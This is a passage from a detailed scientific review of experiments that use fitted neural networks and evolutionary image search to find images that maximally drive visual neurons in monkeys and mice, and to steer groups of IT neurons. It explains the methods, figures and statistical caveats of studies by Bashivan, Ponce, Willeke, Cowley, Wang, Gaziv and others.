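The networks' predictions also lost less accuracy on synthetic images than they had for Bashivan's team. They correlated with the recorded responses at 0.61 both for ordinary photographs and for the synthetic images and their matched crops. The comparison between the studies is loose because they measured accuracy differently and Willeke's team tested only well-predicted neurons. Still, the result shows that a network's accuracy need not drop sharply on images optimized using that network.

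Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2023) ran by far the largest search, in *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*. They fitted a small network to each V4 neuron using data from earlier recording sessions, then used the network to pick the best of 500,000 photographs and to synthesize an image from noise. They tested both kinds of image in later sessions, on 78 neurons in two monkeys.

The average response was 152.8% higher for the synthesized images than for randomly chosen photographs, and 137.3% higher for the best photographs. Each figure has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the gap between them is small compared with the uncertainty. The synthesized images evoked only about 7% more firing than the best photographs. Cowley and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of image tended to drive neurons equally well, even though the networks had predicted that the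 synthesized ones would do better.

This result could mean that half a million photographs include a nearly optimal image for many V4 neurons. It could also mean that errors in the networks limited the synthesized images, and that more accurate networks would produce images that drive the neurons more strongly. Cowley and colleagues favour the second kind of explanation, suggesting that the networks were overconfident about images unlike photographs. But they also advise against ruling out large searches through photographs as a way to find what a neuron prefers, and their results support this.

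| Study | Recording | Natural images searched | Synthetic images compared with the best natural ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo | V4, probably several neurons per site | 640, all shown to the animals | Stronger at 40 of 59 sites, typically by 39% |
| Walker and Sinz | V1, calcium imaging of single cells | 5,000, screened by a network | Stronger in 114 of 150 neurons, significantly in 52 |
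| Willeke and colleagues | V4, single neurons | 5,000, screened by a network | Stronger on average across 55 neurons |
| Cowley and colleagues | V4, electrode recordings | 500,000, screened by a network | About 7% stronger on average across 78 neurons |

The table can't be used to rank the methods. Bashivan's team measured the response to every natural image, so their natural maximum was the highest in the set. The other three studies used a network to choose the photographs and may have missed better ones, which would favour the synthetic images. The 39% and the 7% are still compatible. For the toy neuron with exponentially distributed responses, the best of 500,000 photographs would evoke nearly twice the response of the best of 640, enough to erase a lead of 39%.

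Cowley and colleagues considered these tests coarse, because strongly optimized images push neurons outside their usual working range. They therefore also made small changes to photographs, altering pixel values by an average of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, to raise or lower one neuron's predicted response. The altered photographs looked much like the originals, but those designed to raise responses increased the recorded responses by 83.6% on average, and those designed to lower responses decreased them by 33.2%. The final version of the study, *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, appeared in *Nature* in February 2026.

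### Driving one neuron and not the others

A synthetic image could excite a neuron just because computed patterns strongly drive any neuron. If so, an image made for one neuron should drive other neurons about as well.

Walker and Sinz showed each mouse the images made for all 150 chosen neurons and recorded how every neuron responded to every image. The neurons consistently responded more to the images made for them than to the others, and few images raised a given neuron's response above its baseline. The network's predictions for these images had an average correlation of 0.68 with the recorded responses.

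In V4, Willeke and colleagues found that a synthetic image made for one neuron drove a second neuron less than either the synthetic image made for the second neuron or photographic crops chosen for it. A neuron's response therefore depends more on the pattern in an image than on whether a computer made the image.

In their second test, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo had the program search for an image that would drive one site strongly while keeping the other recorded sites quiet. The McGovern Institute's *Algorithms of intelligence* (2019) calls the target the "one hot neuron". Science News reports that at 25 of 33 sites, the synthetic images confined activity to the target significantly better than natural images did.

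Driving a single site is harder than stretching because the sites were close together. If two neurons respond to different parts of the visual field, the experimenter can put a pattern in one part and leave the other grey. When their receptive fields overlap, the image has to contain something that excites one and not the other. The abstract of the original paper, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity* (2019), reports independent control even of sites with overlapping receptive fields.

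Such differences can be hard to find, since nearby V4 neurons often have similar preferences. Willeke and colleagues showed 25 people two grids of nine synthetic images each and asked which grid looked more consistent. One grid came from neurons recorded along the same probe on one day, and the other came from neurons from different sessions. The observers chose the single-session grid 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

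At the 25 sites that passed the selective test, the synthesized images only had to do better than natural images, not silence the other sites completely, and Bashivan told Science News that the control was not yet perfect. The team also mapped only 5 to 40 of V4's millions of neurons at a time, according to MIT News, so an image that keeps the recorded neighbours quiet may still excite many neurons that nobody recorded.

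That makes it difficult to guess what the monkey saw. In the McGovern Institute's article, DiCarlo says a possible next step is to combine this kind of control with knowledge of how patterns of neural activity give rise to perception. It might then be possible to make an image that looks nothing like a cat but fools the brain into seeing one. None of the four experiments tested whether an animal had mistaken one thing for another.

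### What the images revealed about tuning

The standard description of a V1 neuron's preferred stimulus is a Gabor pattern, a small patch of light and dark stripes that fades out at the edges. To test that description, Walker and Sinz used the network to try many combinations of position, size, orientation, stripe width and phase for each neuron, and picked the Gabor with the highest predicted response. In the mouse, the synthetic image drove 131 of 150 neurons more strongly than the best Gabor did, and the difference was significant in 93. Only two neurons responded significantly more to the Gabor.

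They also compared each synthetic image with the neuron's linear filter, the single template that best predicts its responses to photographs. Across all five mice, 569 of 750 neurons fired more to the synthetic image, 228 of them significantly. Ten fired significantly more to the filter, which is no more than chance would produce.

The choice of neurons helped the synthetic images in both tests. After screening for reliability and accurate prediction, Walker and Sinz had 206 to 346 candidates per mouse. They kept the 150 for which the convolutional network outperformed a linear model by the widest margin, and these neurons are the least likely to respond best to a simple striped pattern. The results show that many mouse V1 neurons prefer something more complicated than a Gabor, but the proportion in V1 as a whole is probably lower than in this sample.

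The synthetic images contained corners, checkerboards, curved strokes and irregular dotted textures. Some linear filters looked like Gabor patterns, but they lacked the fine detail of the synthetic images. The best natural patches looked very similar to the synthetic images, although the network selected them from only 5,000 photographs. Walker and Sinz conclude that the features these neurons prefer are common in natural scenes.

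These images look like cleaned-up versions of ordinary visual features, as expected from the earlier template example. This matters for vulnerability because an image that exploited some quirk of the neuron would probably not resemble anything in the animal's surroundings.

A single best image also doesn't describe everything that excites a neuron. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* describes a later closed-loop experiment with sets of varied images designed to keep a neuron active while differing from its most exciting image. As controls, the researchers changed the most exciting image in random directions, staying closer to it in pixel distance than any of the varied images did. These controls evoked only 55% of the response to the varied images. A smaller change in pixels can therefore reduce a neuron's response more than a larger one, so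 pixel distance is a poor measure of how similar two images are to a neuron.

Ren and Bashivan describe the V4 images that Bashivan's team computed as complex curves and textures with no object that a person could name. Single V4 neurons might prefer such complicated patterns. But each site probably combined several neurons, so the image might instead be a compromise between neurons that each preferred something simpler.

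Willeke and colleagues could separate these explanations because they recorded single neurons, which also preferred complex images. Some neurons preferred textures like fur, grids or the teeth of a comb, while others preferred curved edges or shapes that looked like eyes. Mixing at the electrode is therefore not needed to explain the complexity. Mixing may even hide some complexity, since an image optimized for several neurons at once can average out a distinct shape that only one of them prefers.

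They then computed 50 images for each of 889 well-predicted neurons, starting each search from different noise. Images for the same neuron usually showed the same feature at somewhat different positions, angles and sizes. A computer analysis of visual similarity sorted the images into 17 groups, including one of eye-like patterns. Many of the groups resembled features inside networks trained to recognize objects, although the study's reviewers question how much of this comes from using such a network to model the neurons.

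Because the images show only what a neuron prefers, Cowley and colleagues looked for the mechanism behind the preference by making their networks small enough to analyze. They started with a large group of networks that together had about 150,000 filters and explained about 60% of the variance in V4 responses, after correcting for noise. They used this group to predict responses to 12 million photographs, then trained much smaller networks, each to reproduce the predictions for one neuron. They then removed filters that contributed little, stopping when accuracy had fallen by 5%. The typical pruned network had 164 filters and explained about 55% of the variance, compared with 45% for a standard readout from ResNet-50.

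The image synthesized for one of these small networks was full of dots, and the network responded most to three or four small dots. Four important filters in its third layer each respond to a different curved corner of a dot, and the fourth layer adds up their outputs at each position, so the network responds to dots even though none of its filters is a simple dot detector. The corners of a small dot are so close together that the four outputs overlap and produce a large sum, while those of a large dot are too far apart for the outputs to overlap. Two other filters respond to the long edges of a large dot and reduce the sum. A very small dot produces too little activity in any of the filters.

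The network then adds up the result over the whole image, so each dot of the right size contributes to the total. This helps to explain why the optimized image contained several dots. Cowley and colleagues went on to test dot images in the monkeys and found V4 neurons that behaved like dot detectors.

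## Images evolved from a neuron's own firing

The synthetic images in the V4 and mouse V1 experiments all came from networks fitted to the neurons, so errors in those networks could have shaped the images. Other experiments use no model of the neuron. A program generates pictures, an electrode records the neuron's firing rate for each one, and the program uses those rates to generate the next pictures. The earlier genetic algorithms used a similar loop, but these experiments replace the shape parameters with an image generator, a neural network that produces whole pictures.

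### One generation of XDream

XDream, the method developed by Ponce and colleagues, uses a generator that turns a list of 4,096 numbers, called the image code, into a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels. The generator's developers trained it to reconstruct more than a million photographs from the activity that each one evoked in a late layer of an object-recognition network. A search can also reach codes that no photograph would produce. Rose, Johnson and colleagues (2021) explain in *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* that such codes may give pictures that resemble no object.

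A search starts with 40 codes that produce blurry grey textures. The monkey looks at a small spot while each picture appears once for 100 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for 100 to 200 milliseconds. The pictures are 3 degrees across and cover the neuron's receptive field. To score a picture, the program counts the spikes between 70 and 200 milliseconds after it appears, converts the count to a firing rate and subtracts the background rate.

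The program then keeps the ten codes with the highest scores and makes 30 new ones, each from two parents. To choose the parents, it converts every score to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the generation's average, and picks codes with probability proportional to

e^(0.5 z)

A picture two standard deviations above the average is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to become a parent as an average picture. This preference is mild, so one picture that drew a strong response by chance cannot dominate the population. Each new code gets about three quarters of its numbers from one parent and a quarter from the other. The program then gives each number a one in four chance of mutating, and mutates it by adding a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.75.

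The next generation consists of the ten old codes and 30 new ones. The program shows the ten old pictures again, so a code that survived because of noise has to score well a second time to stay. A search runs for up to 250 generations over one to three hours, depending on how long the monkey is willing to keep looking at the spot. A full run includes 10,000 presentations of about 7,500 different synthetic pictures. In each generation, the program also mixes in 40 presentations of reference pictures, such as faces, places and line drawings, to check whether the neuron's responses are drifting.

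At no point does the program need to know how the response would change with each pixel, which gradient-based synthesis requires.

### Evolved images in IT

Ponce and colleagues ran 46 of these searches at single-unit and multi-unit sites in IT, in six macaques. Firing rose significantly in 45 of the searches. The average rise ranged from 25 to 84 spikes per second across the animals, while the average change in response to the reference pictures ranged from −11 to +9 spikes per second. A general increase in the neurons' excitability therefore cannot explain the result.

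In 25 of the 46 experiments, the highest response to an evolved image differed significantly from the highest response to a reference picture. The evolved image produced the higher response in all but one of those 25. In the other 21, the search improved the images, but the responses to them did not clearly exceed the highest response to a reference picture.

These maxima are less reliable than they look because they come from single presentations. Suppose a site fires at 100 spikes per second to its best reference picture, or 13 spikes on average in the counting window, and late evolved images drive it at the same rate. Some experiments used 108 reference pictures, so a full run would show each of them about 93 times. With Poisson noise, the highest count for the best reference picture would be about 23. Over 5,000 presentations of evolved images, the highest count would be about 28. The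 maximum for evolved images would therefore be more than 20% higher even though both kinds of image drive the site equally well. The statistical test that Ponce and colleagues used shuffles the two sets of responses together, which does not remove the advantage of having more presentations.

The better evidence comes from a well-isolated single neuron in posterior IT, the part of IT closest to V4. The repeat test, two days after the neuron's search, used 2,550 natural images and the best evolved image from each generation. Images from late generations evoked the strongest responses. Three searches on different days all produced a brown object with a smaller pink or brown region on top that had several dark spots. Five of the neuron's ten best natural images showed the head and torso of a monkey, and the evolved images seem to share some of the features those photographs had in common.

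At another site, the most effective natural images evoked about 4 spikes per second more than the evolved images, or 3.7% of the site's maximum rate. These natural images showed a person who looked after the animals every day, wearing the institution's protective mask and gown. The evolved images bore some resemblance to the same person. If the reference set had not included someone the monkey knew, the evolved image would probably have counted as a superstimulus. Ponce and colleagues take the resemblance as a sign that experience plays a major role in what IT neurons prefer.

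The evolved images at other sites varied widely. The image for a site that responded to monkey faces had a tan area with two large black dots side by side and a light patch below. The image for a site that responded to places had shapes with straight edges and corners. Other images contained features that didn't resemble any obvious object, such as a small black square.

To test whether such images relate to ordinary vision, Ponce and colleagues ranked up to 100,300 photographs by their similarity to each evolved image, measured with AlexNet's internal features. In the same session, they showed the same neuron the ten most similar photographs, ten from the middle of the ranking and ten from the bottom. The most similar photographs evoked the strongest responses of the three groups, although the evolved images evoked even stronger ones. The features that make an evolved image effective therefore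 also affect the neuron's responses to photographs.

The method also worked in V1, where researchers can measure a neuron's preferred orientation independently with striped patterns. In six searches at four sites in a seventh monkey, the mix of orientations in the evolved images had an average correlation of 0.59 with the sites' preferred orientations. Shuffling the data reduced the correlation to 0.01.

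### Evolved images against images from a fitted model

The search uses no fitted model, so the strong responses to evolved images cannot be an artefact of one. Ponce and colleagues also compared evolving images with computing them from a fitted model, at two IT sites in one monkey. While they evolved images for each site, they recorded its responses to natural images and used those responses to fit a readout from AlexNet. They then computed images from the fitted model in three ways. Two changed the pixels directly, and the third searched the codes of XDream's generator. In a final session, they showed 1,418 images of all kinds, each 25 to 36 times.

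The evolved images drove the sites significantly more strongly than the images from the fitted model. The sites responded less than the model predicted to its own images and more than it predicted to the evolved ones. Using the model to search the generator's codes did not eliminate the difference in response, so the generator alone cannot explain why the evolved images did better.

This comparison is too narrow to show that direct search always works better, since it covered only two sites and used a simple readout from a late layer of an old network. The V4 models built on robust networks might have done much better. Direct search also uses thousands of presentations to find an image for one site, whereas a single set of recordings can be enough to fit models for many neurons.

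Xiao and Kreiman draw a parallel with attacks on image classifiers whose internal workings are hidden. An attacker can train a substitute model and compute images on it, or query the real classifier directly and learn from its outputs. Fitted networks correspond to the first strategy and XDream to the second. A substitute allows unlimited queries, but its images may not transfer to the target. Direct search avoids the transfer problem but gets only a limited number of noisy responses.

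### Noise, local peaks and adaptation

Xiao and Kreiman tested how well direct search works under these limits by replacing the neuron with units in artificial networks. They chose 100 units from each of four layers in several networks and allowed 10,000 presentations per search. In every layer of CaffeNet, a variant of AlexNet, the optimized images typically activated units more strongly than the best of more than 1.4 million photographs. The same was true of five other networks, except in the early layers of two, and of a network trained on scenes, even though the generator was trained mainly on images of objects.

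Those units responded identically each time an image was shown. To imitate the variability of a real neuron, Xiao and Kreiman added Poisson noise, scaled so that a good image produced about 20 spikes. In two of the five layers tested, the searches still typically produced images that drove units more strongly than the best photograph did. But in CaffeNet's final layer, the resulting images did no better than the best of 10,000 random photographs. The final layer is the most selective, so noisy searches may fail most often for the most selective neurons.

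The noise also changed which search algorithm worked best. Without noise, two alternatives beat the genetic algorithm in the late layers, but with noise, the genetic algorithm performed at least as well as both in every layer. One of the alternatives estimated the slope by making small changes to the code and measuring the difference in response. This method often failed with noise, presumably because the differences were too small to detect in single presentations.

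When the search started from different random codes, the final activation varied by less than 10%, but the resulting images differed in their pixels. Xiao and Kreiman blended pairs of these images by averaging their codes. In the late layers, the blended image activated the unit less than either original did. The two originals could lie on separate peaks of activation, or on a single curved ridge that the straight line between their codes leaves.

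Real neurons show similar variation. Searches on different days produced images that shared some features and differed in others. Ponce and colleagues do not claim to have found the best possible image for any neuron, and they doubt that every neuron has just one. The response to an evolved image is therefore a lower bound on the neuron's maximum response. A longer or less noisy search might find an image that evokes a stronger one.

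Adaptation could also lower the measured response, because the images become more alike as a search goes on and a neuron may respond less to images shown many times. In the posterior IT neuron described above, the response to reference pictures fell by 15.5 spikes per second during the search, while the response to synthetic images rose by 51.5. A later experiment found little evidence that repetition itself reduced responses. In 37 sessions that each repeated an evolved image more than 50 times, only three recording channels showed a significant trend, and all three trends were slightly upward.

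### How much depends on the generator

XDream removes the fitted model but still needs a generator, and every generator produces some images more easily than others. One obvious flaw in XDream's generator is that it sometimes adds a patch with a characteristic shape to the right of centre, whatever the search is for. Ponce and colleagues recognized the patch as an artifact because it also appeared in simulated searches. Without that check, they might have concluded that several neurons preferred it.

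The neuroscientist Binxu Wang is concerned that researchers choose test images using their own visual intuitions and may miss what neurons respond to most, according to the Kempner Institute's *Kempner Researchers Harness Generative AI to Reveal What Neurons “Want”*. Choosing a generator brings back some of this problem, so Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, ran two searches at once for the same neural site, each with a different generator.

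One generator was DeePSim, which was also used in XDream and tends to produce textures and fragments. The other was BigGAN, which produces realistic pictures of whole objects from a code of 256 numbers. Half the numbers control the kind of object, and half control features such as its size and pose. DeePSim is much more flexible. When Wang and Ponce had each generator reproduce 101 photographs, the pixels in DeePSim's versions had a median correlation of 0.89 with the originals, compared with 0.60 for BigGAN. BigGAN often matched the overall colours but put a single humanlike figure in the middle.

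Wang and Ponce made mostly multi-unit recordings from V1, V4 and posterior IT in two macaques. Instead of a genetic algorithm, they used one that draws new codes from a probability distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the codes that scored well. They mixed the pictures from the two generators so that any drift in the recording would affect both searches. After excluding 16 unstable or short sessions, they had 154 pairs of searches.

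They counted a search as successful if two consecutive generations evoked significantly more firing than the first two:

| Area | Successful with DeePSim (texture-like) | Successful with BigGAN (object-like) |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior IT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

In V1, optimizing images with DeePSim worked every time, but a researcher who had only BigGAN would have concluded that optimized images do not work there. A failed search is therefore weak evidence about a neuron unless the generator can produce images that strongly activate that neuron.

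This measure of success is somewhat biased against BigGAN, whose unoptimized pictures evoked more firing in all three areas, leaving less room for improvement. But the final responses show a similar pattern. Among pairs in which both searches succeeded, DeePSim's final images drove V4 sites about 15% more strongly than BigGAN's. In posterior IT, the two sets of images reached almost the same level, and BigGAN reached it in about 18 generations on average, compared with 22 for DeePSim.

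BigGAN is also a more complicated network, which might make it harder to steer. Wang and Ponce reply that this would put it at a disadvantage in every area, whereas the disadvantage disappeared in posterior IT. Their reply is reasonable, but the generators differ in architecture, training and number of dimensions, and we can't tell from this experiment which difference matters.

Artificial networks did not reproduce the result from posterior IT. When Wang and Ponce ran the same pair of searches on network units, DeePSim reached higher activations in every layer, including the final layer that classifies objects, though the gap was smaller in later layers. Models fitted to neurons are often built on such networks, so a model of an IT neuron could inherit a preference for texture that the neuron does not have.

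These paired searches add little to the evidence about superstimuli. Wang and Ponce measured how much each search improved on its own starting point, and they included only ten reference images, which they used to check that the recording was stable.

### Similar parts in different pictures

The two generators could drive the same site equally well with pictures that looked very different. At one site in posterior IT, DeePSim's search ended with a brown curved surface and BigGAN's with a birdlike creature standing on grass. The creature's neck had a curved edge like that of the brown surface. At another site, both pictures had an orange-red feature in the same place, inside a dark rounded object in one and a jumble of colours in the other.

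To find out whether such matches were common, Wang and Ponce looked for the part of each picture that mattered most. They used AlexNet's features at each position to predict the site's responses to all the pictures in a search, then mapped where the predictions worked best. The maps from the two generators had a median correlation of 0.13 when they came from the same site and 0.004 when they came from different sites. The optimized pictures themselves had an average similarity of 0.414 for the same site and 0.397 for different sites, a gap of only about a fifth of a standard deviation.

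The overlap is therefore real on average but small. Wang and Ponce think it supports the view that neurons respond to local features that can appear in many objects. They also accept that some sites may respond to unrelated things. Most sites were multi-unit, so one neuron might have preferred the first picture and its neighbour the second.

If the local account is right, the birdlike picture drove the site mostly because of one curved edge. In that case, a recognizable object in an evolved image is weak evidence that the neuron signals that object. It is even weaker evidence about what the monkey saw, which these experiments did not test, since the monkeys only had to keep looking at a spot.

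### When the firing happens

Responses in posterior IT also differed in timing, although their averages were equal. DeePSim's images evoked more firing from about 50 to 90 milliseconds after they appeared, and BigGAN's evoked more from about 110 milliseconds onwards. In V4, DeePSim's images evoked more firing from 50 to 110 milliseconds, after which responses to the two were similar.

The search algorithm did not select for this pattern, since it used only the average firing rate between 50 and 200 milliseconds. Other studies have found that the information carried by visual neurons changes during a response, for example from coarse to fine detail or from parts to wholes. The later advantage of object-like images is consistent with those findings but does not identify the circuit responsible.

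A neuron's preferred image also depends on the time window in which its spikes are counted. A search in posterior IT that used only the first 90 milliseconds would probably have favoured DeePSim, while one that started counting at 110 milliseconds would have favoured BigGAN.

### Tuning curves around an evolved image

After a search ends, researchers can change the evolved image in a controlled way and measure how the neuron's response changes. Ponce and colleagues suggested that evolved images might lie far along some dimension the neuron measures, past anything the animal would normally see. If so, the response might keep rising as the image became more extreme. Some earlier studies of face neurons had found such ramp-shaped tuning, but Wang and Ponce (2022), in *Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream*, found smooth, bell-shaped tuning around images evolved with XDream's generator.

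In the later study, they repeated the test with BigGAN in four monkeys. Let z* be the average code at the end of a search, G the generator and f the response of the site. They chose a direction v in the space of codes and measured

r(α) = f( G( z* + αv ) )

for nine values of α, including zero. They adjusted the step sizes so that the pictures changed by similar amounts in every direction, as judged by a computer measure of perceptual similarity. They did this for 10 to 20 directions per experiment and showed each image five to seven times.

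The shape of the curve depended on how much the search had raised the neuron's firing. After strong increases, 52% of the curves with significant tuning were bell-shaped and 12% were ramps. After weaker increases, 25% were bell-shaped and 36% were ramps. This pattern would be expected if strong searches ended near the neuron's peak response, where firing falls in both directions, and weaker searches ended partway up, where firing still rises in one direction. The same neuron could therefore show either kind of tuning, depending on which images an experimenter used.

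Even the strong searches usually did not end at the image that produced the highest response. Of 342 significant curves, 86 peaked at the final image and another 106 peaked one step away. Noise may have shifted some of the peaks, since each point was the average of only a few presentations. But the results also suggest that small further changes to the image could have raised the response at some sites.

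A response peak among BigGAN's images may not be a peak among all possible images. At V4 sites where both generators succeeded, BigGAN's search usually levelled off at a lower response than DeePSim's images reached.

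## Steering groups of neurons and silencing them

The researchers who evolved images in IT tried to raise the firing of one site and ignored the rest. An object's identity depends on activity across many neurons, so controlling what an animal sees would probably require controlling a whole group. Bashivan's team tried a simple version of this in V4, driving one site while keeping its neighbours quiet. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) aimed for more exact control in IT, altering photographs so that chosen sites would fire more while every other recorded site responded as it had to the original.

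### Why neighbouring sites move together

Changing one site's response without changing the others' is harder than just exciting that site, because the responses of different sites are correlated. If the responses of two sites, A and B, to photographs have a correlation of 0.8, a photograph that drives A one standard deviation above its average will typically drive B 0.8 standard deviations above its own. Each photograph can be plotted as a point, with A's response on one axis and B's on the other, each measured in that site's standard deviations. The points form a long, narrow cloud along the diagonal, with a standard deviation of 1.34 along the diagonal and 0.45 across it.

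An image that raises both sites' responses by one standard deviation moves the pair along the cloud. If the responses follow a bell curve, about one photograph in seven moves the pair at least that far in that direction. An image that raises A by one standard deviation and lowers B by one moves the pair the same distance across the cloud, and only about one photograph in 1,300 moves it at least that far in that direction.

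Such a state may be rare but still possible. Two sites can have correlated responses because the features that drive them usually appear together in photographs, as eyes and fur do. A synthetic image can contain one feature without the other, so it can drive one site without driving the other. But the correlation can also arise because the sites receive much of the same input, and if they share all of it, no image will change one site's response without changing the other's. Experimenters can't use responses to photographs to distinguish these cases, so they have to synthesize an image and test it.

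### Target effect and side effect

With ten sites, the group's response to an image is a point in a space with ten axes. Let f(x) be the list of responses to an image x, and let δ be a change to its pixels. The resulting change in the group's activity is

Δ = f(x + δ) − f(x)

The experimenters choose a target direction û, a list with one number per site that gives the proportions in which they want the sites to change. They scale it to length 1. They then split Δ into movement along the target and movement at right angles to it:

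T = Δ · û

S = ‖Δ − T û‖ / √(n − 1)

Here n is the number of sites, and the double bars mean the length of the list. T is the target effect, which Gaziv and colleagues call direction modulation, and S is the side effect, which they call direction orthogonal modulation.

Suppose an altered photograph raises A by 3 and B by 1. If the target was A alone, û is (1, 0), so T is 3 and S is 1. If the target was an equal rise in both, û is (0.71, 0.71), so T is 2.8 and S is 1.4.

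Dividing by √(n − 1) makes S an average over all the directions at right angles to the target. Without it, the side effect would grow with the number of recorded sites, because each added site adds a direction in which the response can deviate from the target.

Gaziv and colleagues also rescaled the responses so that, over about 50 photographs, the group varied by one standard deviation in every direction and the correlations disappeared. A shift of 4 in these units is about the distance from a site's lowest natural response to its highest. The rescaling makes different groups of sites comparable, but it also slightly changes what it means to shift site A alone. If the new axes stay as close as possible to the original sites, and A and B correlate at 0.8, a shift of 1 along A's new axis raises A by 0.89 standard deviations and B by 0.45. That rise in B counts as part of the target. With a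 correlation of 0.2, B rises by only 0.1. For their single-site tests, Gaziv and colleagues chose sites partly for low correlations, and the conclusions hardly changed when they scaled each site separately and left the correlations in.

### The side-effect budget

To compute a change to a photograph, the program makes this quantity as small as possible:

L = (1 − T/1000)² + 1,000,000 × max(0, S − b)

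The first term falls as the target effect grows. The number 1,000 is just a value too large for the effect to reach. The second term is zero while the side effect stays within a limit b, and becomes very large once it exceeds b. Gaziv and colleagues set b between 0.1 and 0.5 standard deviations and ran about 5,000 steps of gradient descent per photograph.

The trade-off is easy to calculate for two neurons, A and B, that each compare the image with a template. Suppose the templates have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and the change to the image is just large enough to raise A's response by 3 standard deviations if all of it lies along A's template. That change would also raise B's response by 2.4 standard deviations. To raise A's response without raising B's, the program has to use the part of A's template that is unrelated to B's, which has a length of √(1 − 0.8²), or 0.6. If a fraction c of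 the change's length lies along B's template and a fraction s along the unrelated part, with c² + s² = 1, then B's response rises by 3c and A's by 3(0.8c + 0.6s).

| Budget for B (standard deviations) | Rise in A | Rise in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.80 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.88 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.17 | 0.5 |
| No limit | 3.00 | 2.40 |

Keeping B's response unchanged reduces the effect on A by 40%. The reduction would be 86% if the templates had a similarity of 0.99, and 100% if they were identical. Each additional site adds another template to avoid.

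Gaziv and colleagues' fitted models behaved less favourably. With a budget of zero, the program found no change to the image that affected the target. They attribute this to correlated responses, but the objective may have contributed. Exceeding the budget by a thousandth of a standard deviation adds 1,000 to L, while a whole standard deviation of progress on the target subtracts only 0.002, so a program that moves in finite steps can hardly leave its starting point when the budget is zero.

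### Ten sites in IT

The study includes six experiments in three macaques, with multi-unit recordings from two or three electrode arrays in each animal's IT. Each experiment took two days. On the first day, the monkey saw 10,000 to 11,000 photographs twice each, for 100 milliseconds at a time with a grey screen in between, which adds up to more than an hour of viewing. The researchers also showed another 1,000 photographs to check the model.

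Overnight, the researchers fitted a robust ResNet-50 to the sites that responded most reliably, typically about ten. They then computed altered versions of photographs not used for fitting. On the second day, they showed the originals and altered versions in random order, about 40 times each, and counted spikes from 70 to 170 milliseconds after each image appeared.

In one experiment, the targets were single sites in a group of seven, and the researchers altered 50 photographs separately for each target. They describe three of the sites in detail:

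| Target site | Average rise (standard deviations) | Range over the 50 original photographs (spikes per second) | Average for the altered photographs (spikes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 | 54–294 | 514 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 78–223 | 252 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 27–164 | 152 |

Each site's firing rose strongly when it was the target. The firing of the other two sites was meant to stay constant, and the change was usually close to zero.

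The first site's result is the most striking, because its average response to the altered photographs was 75% above its response to the best original. At the second site, the average was 13% above. At the third, the altered photographs evoked far more firing than their own originals but slightly less than the best original, so a large increase from an ordinary starting point doesn't necessarily take a site past its natural maximum. Fifty photographs is also a small set for measuring that maximum. For the toy neuron with exponentially distributed responses, a response 75% above the best of 50 would match the best of about 1,500. That comparison understates the first site's result, though, because 514 is an average over 50 different pictures rather than the response to one.

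### How precise the steering was

Four more experiments used groups of ten sites. Each target was an equal rise in up to five of the ten, which allows 637 directions. The researchers tested ten directions per experiment, each on 50 photographs.

The average target effect was 2.7 standard deviations. It was 2.6 times the side effect when the researchers calculated the side effect separately for each photograph, and 4.9 times when they first averaged the changes over all the photographs. They corrected the side effects for noise, which would otherwise make even perfect steering look imprecise.

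Because S is an average over nine directions, the total unwanted movement is three times as large. With a target effect of 2.7 and a ratio of 2.6, S is about 1.0 and the total is about 3.1. For a typical photograph, the group therefore moved slightly further in unwanted directions than in the target direction. Movement in a random direction would give a ratio of about 1 for a group of any size, so the images did steer the group, but they were still far from moving only the chosen sites. The side effects were also at least twice the program's limit.

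The ratio of 4.9 is higher because the side effects pointed in different directions for different photographs and partly cancelled in the average. If they had been unrelated, averaging over 50 photographs would have shrunk them about sevenfold. They shrank about twofold, so part of the side effect must have been the same for every photograph. Gaziv and colleagues did not record from the brain areas that receive signals from IT, but they suggest that these areas might do the same averaging if they combine inputs over a second or two. In their data, averaging over 5 to 10 images was enough to nearly double the ratio.

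The choice of targets probably raised the averages. Before each experiment, the researchers used the fitted model to predict how far the group could move in each of the 637 directions. For three of the four experiments, they picked the eight directions with the largest predicted effects and the two with the smallest. For the fourth, they picked directions spread evenly across the ranking. At least 24 of the 40 directions were therefore among those with the largest predicted effects.

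Directions in which the model predicted large shifts tended to give larger shifts in the monkeys, although the model's accuracy varied between animals. A model fitted to photographs can therefore partly predict which patterns of activity are harder to reach.

### A new change for every photograph

Steering neurons would be much easier if one fixed pattern worked when added to any picture. Such a pattern exists for a neuron that adds up how well an image matches its template, because adding the pattern always raises the response by the same amount. IT neurons are much less linear, so the effect of a fixed pattern can depend on the picture.

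Gaziv and colleagues used one of their fitted models to look for a fixed pattern that would work across photographs. They computed changes for 50 photographs together and penalized differences between the changes. As they increased the penalty, the predicted target effect shrank to nothing. They also tried seven standard Adobe Photoshop effects, which the model predicted would mostly produce weaker target effects and larger side effects. The researchers did not show the fixed patterns to the monkeys, but if the predictions are right, anyone trying to steer an animal's IT would have to know each image before it reached the eye and compute a new change for it.

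Eye movements normally change the image on the retina several times a second. To imitate these changes, the researchers photographed twelve scenes with a smartphone and cut eight crops from each. They showed the crops in a fixed order for about 180 milliseconds each, with 20 milliseconds between them. The monkey kept its gaze still, so the test reproduced the sequence of images without the eye movements that would normally cause it.

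For this test the researchers chose eleven target directions in a group of six sites. Each direction was one column of a grid, and together the columns formed the MIT logo. They altered every crop for every direction and averaged the recorded changes over the 96 crops. The logo was clearly recognizable in the averages, though here too averaging helped by hiding side effects that varied from crop to crop. The typical target effect was 2.9 standard deviations, not significantly different from the 3.2 in the standard procedure.

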